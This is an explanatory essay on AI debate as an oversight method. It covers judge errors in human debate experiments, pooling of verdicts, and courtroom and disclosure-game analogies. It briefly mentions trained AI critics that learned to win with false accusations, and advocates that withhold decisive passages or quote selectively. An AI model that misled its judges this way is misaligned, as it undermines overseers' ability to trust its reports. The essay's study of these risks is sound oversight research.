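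The judge asked both debaters for evidence of a joke. The correct debater explained that there was no line to quote because the joke was an irony in the plot. The incorrect debater could find no passage about a ransom either, and blamed this on the text breaking off too soon. A careful judge might have ruled against the ransom, since a ransom plot would normally leave some trace in the story, but that inference would have been weaker than usual because both debaters had only part of the story.

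The judge decided on the debaters' conduct. The correct debater had said that the emeralds were already on Jupiter, and the opponent quoted a passage placing them on Mars. The correct debater admitted having read too quickly. The mistake had no bearing on which answer was right, but the judge wrote that this debater had twice been "caught in a flat-out lie" and gave the wrong answer, the ransom, a 90% probability. When the text can't settle a question, a judge may decide it on small errors that quotations can prove, so an opponent who searches for such errors can win without any evidence for their own answer.

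This problem could be worse outside short stories. Michael and colleagues point out that some expert knowledge comes from patterns across very many examples, and that an expert may be unable to justify it with a few passages. They suggest testing debate on questions that depend on such knowledge. In the meantime, judges can report a probability near 50% when a debate is uninformative, but asking them for probabilities does not guarantee that they will, as the 90% in *Jupiter's Joke* shows.

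Some of the mistakes in debates had nothing to do with the advocates or the quotations they chose. In 13% of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues labelled, the question rested on a false assumption or the official answer was plainly wrong. In a debate about a story called *Rx*, one debater opened by telling the judge that neither answer was correct, then tried to guess what the question writer had been thinking.

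### Pooling several judges

Combining several judges' verdicts improved accuracy more than any other remedy that researchers have tested on people. Khan and colleagues had four to eight human verdicts on each question under each procedure, and used them to calculate how accurate groups of different sizes would have been under several voting rules.

A simple majority counts all judges equally, while other rules give more weight to confident ones. Suppose three judges each put 55% on the wrong answer and two each put 90% on the right one. The wrong answer wins a simple majority by three votes to two, but the right answer wins if the judges' confidence is added up. Another rule squares the confidence before adding it, which gives confident judges even more influence. The rules that used confidence did best, and with them groups of six judges reached 95% to 98% accuracy in debates.

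Weighting judgments by confidence helps with mistakes like those about Paul and Haron Gorka, where judges were only 55% sure of the wrong answer. It would do harm in a case like *Stalemate in Space*, where the judge was 99% sure of the wrong answer.

The size of the improvement also affects how the labels should be read. Poor quotation seems to have made wrong verdicts more likely, but not inevitable. If it had made them inevitable, most judges of the same question would have been wrong together, and pooling would have helped little. Six judges who are each right 88% of the time and err independently would reach a correct majority about 99% of the time, and the pooled results came close to that. But with only 47 questions, such accuracy means about one or two wrong answers, so the estimate is rough.

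Khan and colleagues do not establish why pooling helped. It may have evened out individual judges' mistakes, or differences in how well the correct debater had argued. In the interactive sessions, the judges' questions led to different debates about the same story, so adding a second judge also added a second debate and another chance that someone would quote the missing passage.

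## Courts, mock trials and disclosure games

When advocates for the correct answer lost a debate, they usually lost because they failed to find or use the right passage. Defenders of adversarial trials argue that opposing lawyers are good at finding and using the right evidence, because each has a reason to search for whatever the other would leave out. Psychologists tested that claim on law students in the 1970s. Economists have since paid people to show each other selected evidence, and measured how much the audience allows for what is missing.

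### Partisan and neutral lawyers

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, gave 104 first-year law students a fictional self-defence case. Adams stabbed his old friend Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him to the floor of a tavern and threw an object towards him. The only issue was whether the stabbing was justified.

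The students acted as lawyers, working in separate cubicles. They had five chances to buy facts about the case, at a rising price, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Half were partisans, who represented one of the men and expected their pay to depend partly on the verdict. The experimenters told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters also set the share of facts the students found that favoured their side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

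Partisans bought more facts than neutral lawyers only when most of the evidence was against them. Partisans who faced another partisan bought an average of 27.5 facts when 25% of the evidence favoured them, and 17.0 when 75% did.

The lawyers passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, even when they knew the other lawyer was also a partisan. The next table shows the approximate balance of facts the judge would have received from both lawyers combined.

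| Balance of the facts found (first side–second side) | Two neutral lawyers | Partisan for the first side, neutral opponent | Two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |

Two lawyers who each cherry-pick can therefore give the judge a balanced picture if they search equally hard, because each supplies the kind of fact that the other leaves out. The bottom right figure differs from 25–75 because the weaker side searched harder. The weaker side would have about 7 favorable facts (a quarter of 27.5) and the stronger side about 13 (three quarters of 17), so a judge who received only those facts would see a split of roughly 35–65.

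When the evidence was balanced, a neutral second lawyer did less to offset the partisan lawyer, because the neutral lawyer also passed on facts that helped the partisan. When 75% of the facts favoured the partisan's client, the judge would have received a split of 88–12. So someone checking a possibly selective account may do better to ask a second reader for the case against it than for a balanced assessment.

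According to Lind and colleagues, the weaker side's extra effort protects the judge if the first facts to turn up were unrepresentative, but hides the strength of the other side's case if they were representative. In a debate about a story, the weaker side is usually defending the wrong answer, and its extra effort goes into finding lines that seem to support that answer.

Partisans passed on slightly more unfavourable facts when their opponent was also a partisan. Lind and colleagues suspect they did so by mistake, rather than because the prospect of opposition made them more candid. The students who passed on more of these facts also tended to overestimate how much of the evidence favoured their side, so they may have misread some damaging facts as helpful.

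No judge decided the case, so the experiment doesn't show which arrangement leads to more accurate verdicts. Each combination of roles and evidence had only eight or ten students, and some students had no real opponent, so the researchers formed the pairs afterwards. Two partisans didn't present reliably more separate facts than two neutral lawyers. Both kinds of pair averaged between 18 and 20.

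### Selecting from a larger pool

A judge who hears from only one advocate could still discount what that advocate shows. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 414 students at Columbia University and New York University did this.

A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn held balls marked A, B, C or D, and 45% of the balls in the red urn were As, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and a set of balls drawn from it. The sender could show some of these balls to another student, the receiver, but could not forge any. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher estimates, whatever the urn's colour, while receivers earned more on average for accurate ones.

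If the sender has drawn only one ball and shows an A, the chance that the urn is red is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If the sender has drawn 50 balls and shows an A as the best of them, the chance is barely above 50%, because a yellow urn also yields at least one A in 99.5% of 50-ball draws.

Receivers allowed for this, but not enough. After seeing a single A, they guessed 82% on average when it was the only ball drawn, and 64% when the sender had chosen it from 50. Some senders were more honest than they needed to be, which made an A slightly more informative than in the calculation. The table therefore compares receivers' guesses with the best possible guesses given how senders actually behaved. Its last column gives the correlation between the guess and the true colour, which would be 1 if receivers always knew the colour and 0 if they learned nothing.

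| Balls the sender could show | Balls drawn | Average overestimate (percentage points) | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.7 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 10.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 12.1 | 0.15 |

In the theory of disclosure, an empty restaurant window reveals a bad hygiene grade. This inference depends on the audience noticing that something is missing. When senders had drawn no more balls than they were allowed to show, they left about a third of the places empty, so receivers could notice the omission. When senders had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they filled between 95% and 100% of the places. A consultant who uses the whole quotation allowance likewise leaves no gap for the judge to notice.

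The quotation limits in debate experiments correspond to the number of balls a sender may show. In Farina and colleagues' data, raising that number from one to three helped the receiver a great deal when the sender had drawn 10 balls, but made no clear difference when the sender had drawn 50. They nevertheless conclude that showing more evidence always helps the receiver. A long story has far more than 50 lines to choose from, so doubling a lone consultant's quotation limit may do little. The comparison is loose because a single line sometimes settles a question about a story, while no ball can settle the colour of the urn. It fits questions about a story's general mood better.

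With 10 or 50 balls, senders were already filling every place, so requiring them to do so would not have helped. Farina and colleagues suggest naming the items that a sender must disclose, as when a recruiter asks about particular parts of a candidate's work history. The judge of *Muck Man* did this by asking for words 844 to 866. Farina and colleagues warn that this can also leave the receiver with less information, because a sender with more to choose from can sometimes convey more.

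A minority of senders were reluctant to mislead and often showed their worst balls when the urn was yellow, although this cost them money. They made up 17% of the senders who could show three balls out of 50, and earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best balls.

Unlike most readers of a selective account, the receivers knew exactly how many balls the sender had drawn. Someone who hears three quotations from an unfamiliar archive doesn't know whether the advocate chose them from four relevant passages or four hundred.

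### When the judge relaxes

Adding a competitor can change how the audience behaves as well as how the advocates do. *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment in which sellers could disclose information selectively and buyers bid for their goods. Competition made sellers disclose more, but buyers also became less sceptical about what sellers still withheld, which cancelled out the benefit. Describing the situation as competitive was enough to change how buyers behaved. The researchers compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks once they feel safer.

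A judge could likewise become less careful on learning that a debate has two sides, even if the second advocate has barely read the source. Elasky and colleagues' gpt-oss judge did less of its own checking once it had a critic. If the opponent is weak, the judge may be better off with a lone advocate, who at least gives the judge a reason to be careful.

But competing sellers, like the restaurants in the formal models, are not opposed in the way debaters are. The harm is also not inevitable, since Sheth (2021) found that competition between senders increased disclosure and left receivers better off.

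In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) report an experiment in which two senders had directly opposed interests. Participants played in groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round the computer drew a number between −100 and 100, and the decision maker had to guess whether it was negative (red) or positive (black). Both senders saw the number. The first always wanted the decision maker to choose black, and the second always wanted red. They could report a false number, at a cost that rose with its distance from the truth. In one version only the first sender reported, and in the other both did.

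Hearing both senders did not make decisions more accurate. Each sender misled the decision maker less often when the other could also report, but two senders were now trying to mislead instead of one. Together they spent about twice as much on false reports as a single sender did.

These senders could only state a number. If one reports 30 and the other reports −20, the decision maker knows that at least one is lying, but neither sender can produce evidence or point out what is wrong with the other's report. Opposed interests alone were therefore not enough. A debater who can quote from a hidden text can do more, because a verified quotation gives the judge evidence that the other side can't make up.

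Albertazzi and colleagues also describe mock trials that Block and colleagues used in 2000 to compare adversarial and inquisitorial procedures when the parties had different information. Auditors enforced a rule against perjury, and a party who broke it lost all their potential earnings. The rule covered embellishment as well as falsification, so it went much further than software that checks quotations word for word. Debates about a hidden text could use a similar auditor to penalize misleading framing. But the auditor would have to read the text, and the judge might then do better to ask the auditor for the answer.

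### The rule of completeness

American federal courts leave it to the opposing party to correct a misleading extract. Under Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, known as the rule of completeness, when one party introduces part of a statement, the opponent may bring in any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness the court ought to consider at the same time.

Until 2023, a party could sometimes block the correction by calling it hearsay. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. A 2021 report by the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, included in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2025), gives the example of a murder defendant who admits having owned the weapon but says in the same statement that he sold it months before the killing. If the prosecution introduces only the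 admission, the jury will think he admitted owning the weapon at the time of the crime. Some courts nevertheless allowed the prosecution to keep out the part about the sale.

The committee considered this unfair, reasoning that a party who presents a distorted version of a statement forfeits the right to object to whatever is needed to correct it. The amended rule therefore lets the opponent complete a statement even over a hearsay objection. The trial court still decides whether the jury may treat the added part as evidence that the sale took place or only as context for the admission.

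The old rule also covered only written and recorded statements. Most courts already let a party complete an unrecorded conversation, but they relied on a different rule or on older case law. The committee wanted one rule to cover all these disputes because they often come up mid-trial, when lawyers have little time for research. The final version, which took effect on December 1, 2023 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2023), applies to every kind of statement, including those made through conduct or sign language (John Marshall Law School, 2023). States have their own versions, and Pennsylvania's still requires a written or recorded statement and doesn't mention hearsay objections (Pennsylvania courts, 2025).

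The rule applies only when the extract creates a false impression of the statement itself and the added part corrects that impression. Evidence that merely contradicts the extract does not qualify. An advocate who quoted "In her first year her work was brilliant" from the letter of reference would have to accept the next sentence too. The debater in *Stalemate in Space* would likewise have to accept the continuation of the line about Perat's probe.

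The rule probably would not have helped in *The Cool War*. The quotation about disturbances close to the United States represents Pashkov's words fairly, and the later passages that reveal his real purpose do not change what he said. An opponent would have to find those passages and present them as independent evidence.

Where the rule does apply, opponents can have the missing part introduced at the same time as the extract. Debaters in the experiments with hidden texts lacked this advantage. To restore a missing sentence, they had to wait for another turn and use up part of a small quotation allowance. Debates could let opponents add the sentences around any quotation without using a turn or any of their allowance. Some opponents would abuse that right by surrounding a sound quotation with irrelevant text. A trial judge can read the omitted part and rule on whether fairness requires it,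 but the judge of a debate about a hidden text can't.

### Objections to adversarial trials

Critics of adversarial trials object mainly that the two sides are seldom equal. Lehman and Phelps, in *Adversary System*, ask whether people with limited means can get the same legal services as the wealthy. An economic model in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) partly supports this objection. In the model, the adversarial procedure costs society less for any given quality of justice, but how much each party can spend on investigation depends on its wealth, which can lead to large inequalities. In an inquisitorial procedure, the state can control all the spending.

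Partisan lawyers can also distort the evidence before the trial begins. In two experiments with about 50 witnesses each, people watched a film of a fight, talked to a lawyer, and testified a week later. Witnesses who had talked to a partisan lawyer tended to shade their testimony in favour of that lawyer's client, and this affected how people who had not seen the film judged the facts. The effect depended on the lawyer's personality, and less manipulative partisans often got testimony that hurt their own client.

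A hidden text avoids this problem because coaching cannot change its words. It also reduces the risk of ambush, in which one side produces evidence that the other has had no chance to examine. Both debaters have the whole text from the start, so either can look up a surprising quotation and reply to it, unless it comes in the last speech.

Cross-examination is supposed to expose what a witness or an opponent has withheld, but it can also mislead. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* models two parties who gather evidence and choose what to disclose. Each can question the other to persuade the court that relevant information is missing. Without suitable safeguards, this questioning makes the court's decisions worse. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained likewise learned to win with false accusations.

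### Two copies of the same model

The objection about inequality applies less to AI debate. Michael and colleagues define debate as an argument between equally capable experts, and two copies of one model are closer to equal than any two lawyers. The copies have the same skill and reading speed, and the organizer can give them the same number of attempts at each speech.

That equality lasts only as long as one organizer controls both sides. If the parties to a contract dispute each bring their own AI advocate, the richer one can pay for a stronger model, or generate many more speeches and use the best, much as it can pay for better lawyers now.

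Even identical advocates may not have equally good material. In the formal models, *q* and *r* were the chances that the correct and the incorrect advocate find a convincing quotation. If equal skill means that each can discredit the other's quotation with the same probability *s*, the accuracy formula becomes

(1 + (*q* − *r*)(1 − *s*))/2.

Accuracy is above 50% only if *q* is larger than *r*, which depends on the text and the question. With *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.6, debate is 52.5% accurate if *q* is 0.7 and 45% accurate if *q* is 0.4. The lower value might apply to *Jupiter's Joke*, where the correct answer was an irony in the plot that no line stated. Making both advocates better at discrediting quotations only moves accuracy closer to 50%.

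Lind's experiment with law students found the same thing using evidence instead of formulas. The experimenters assigned roles at random, so neither side was more skilled on average. The side with 25% of the facts still had a weaker case, although it looked stronger than those facts justified.

Copies of the same model may also overlook the same passage, and both may then argue sincerely from an incomplete reading. This matters little when one copy deliberately hides a line, because the other has probably noticed it too. None of the debate experiments measured how often both copies miss a passage, but when Hu and colleagues ran the same model five times on misleading posts, it tended to accept the same rumours each time.

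Having two different models debate, rather than two copies of one model, may not help much. Suppose each debater overlooks the decisive passage in 30% of documents. The correct advocate then lacks the passage in 30% of debates, whether the debaters are copies that always overlook the same passages or different models whose oversights are independent. In 21% of debates between different models, only the incorrect advocate has found the passage, and it has every reason to withhold it.

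Putting different models on the same side would help more. If two models with independent oversights searched the text on behalf of the correct advocate, both would overlook the passage in only 9% of documents. A second copy of the first model would help only to the extent that its oversights differed from those of the first. To keep the sides equal, the incorrect advocate would also need a second model, which would probably help it find more misleading lines.
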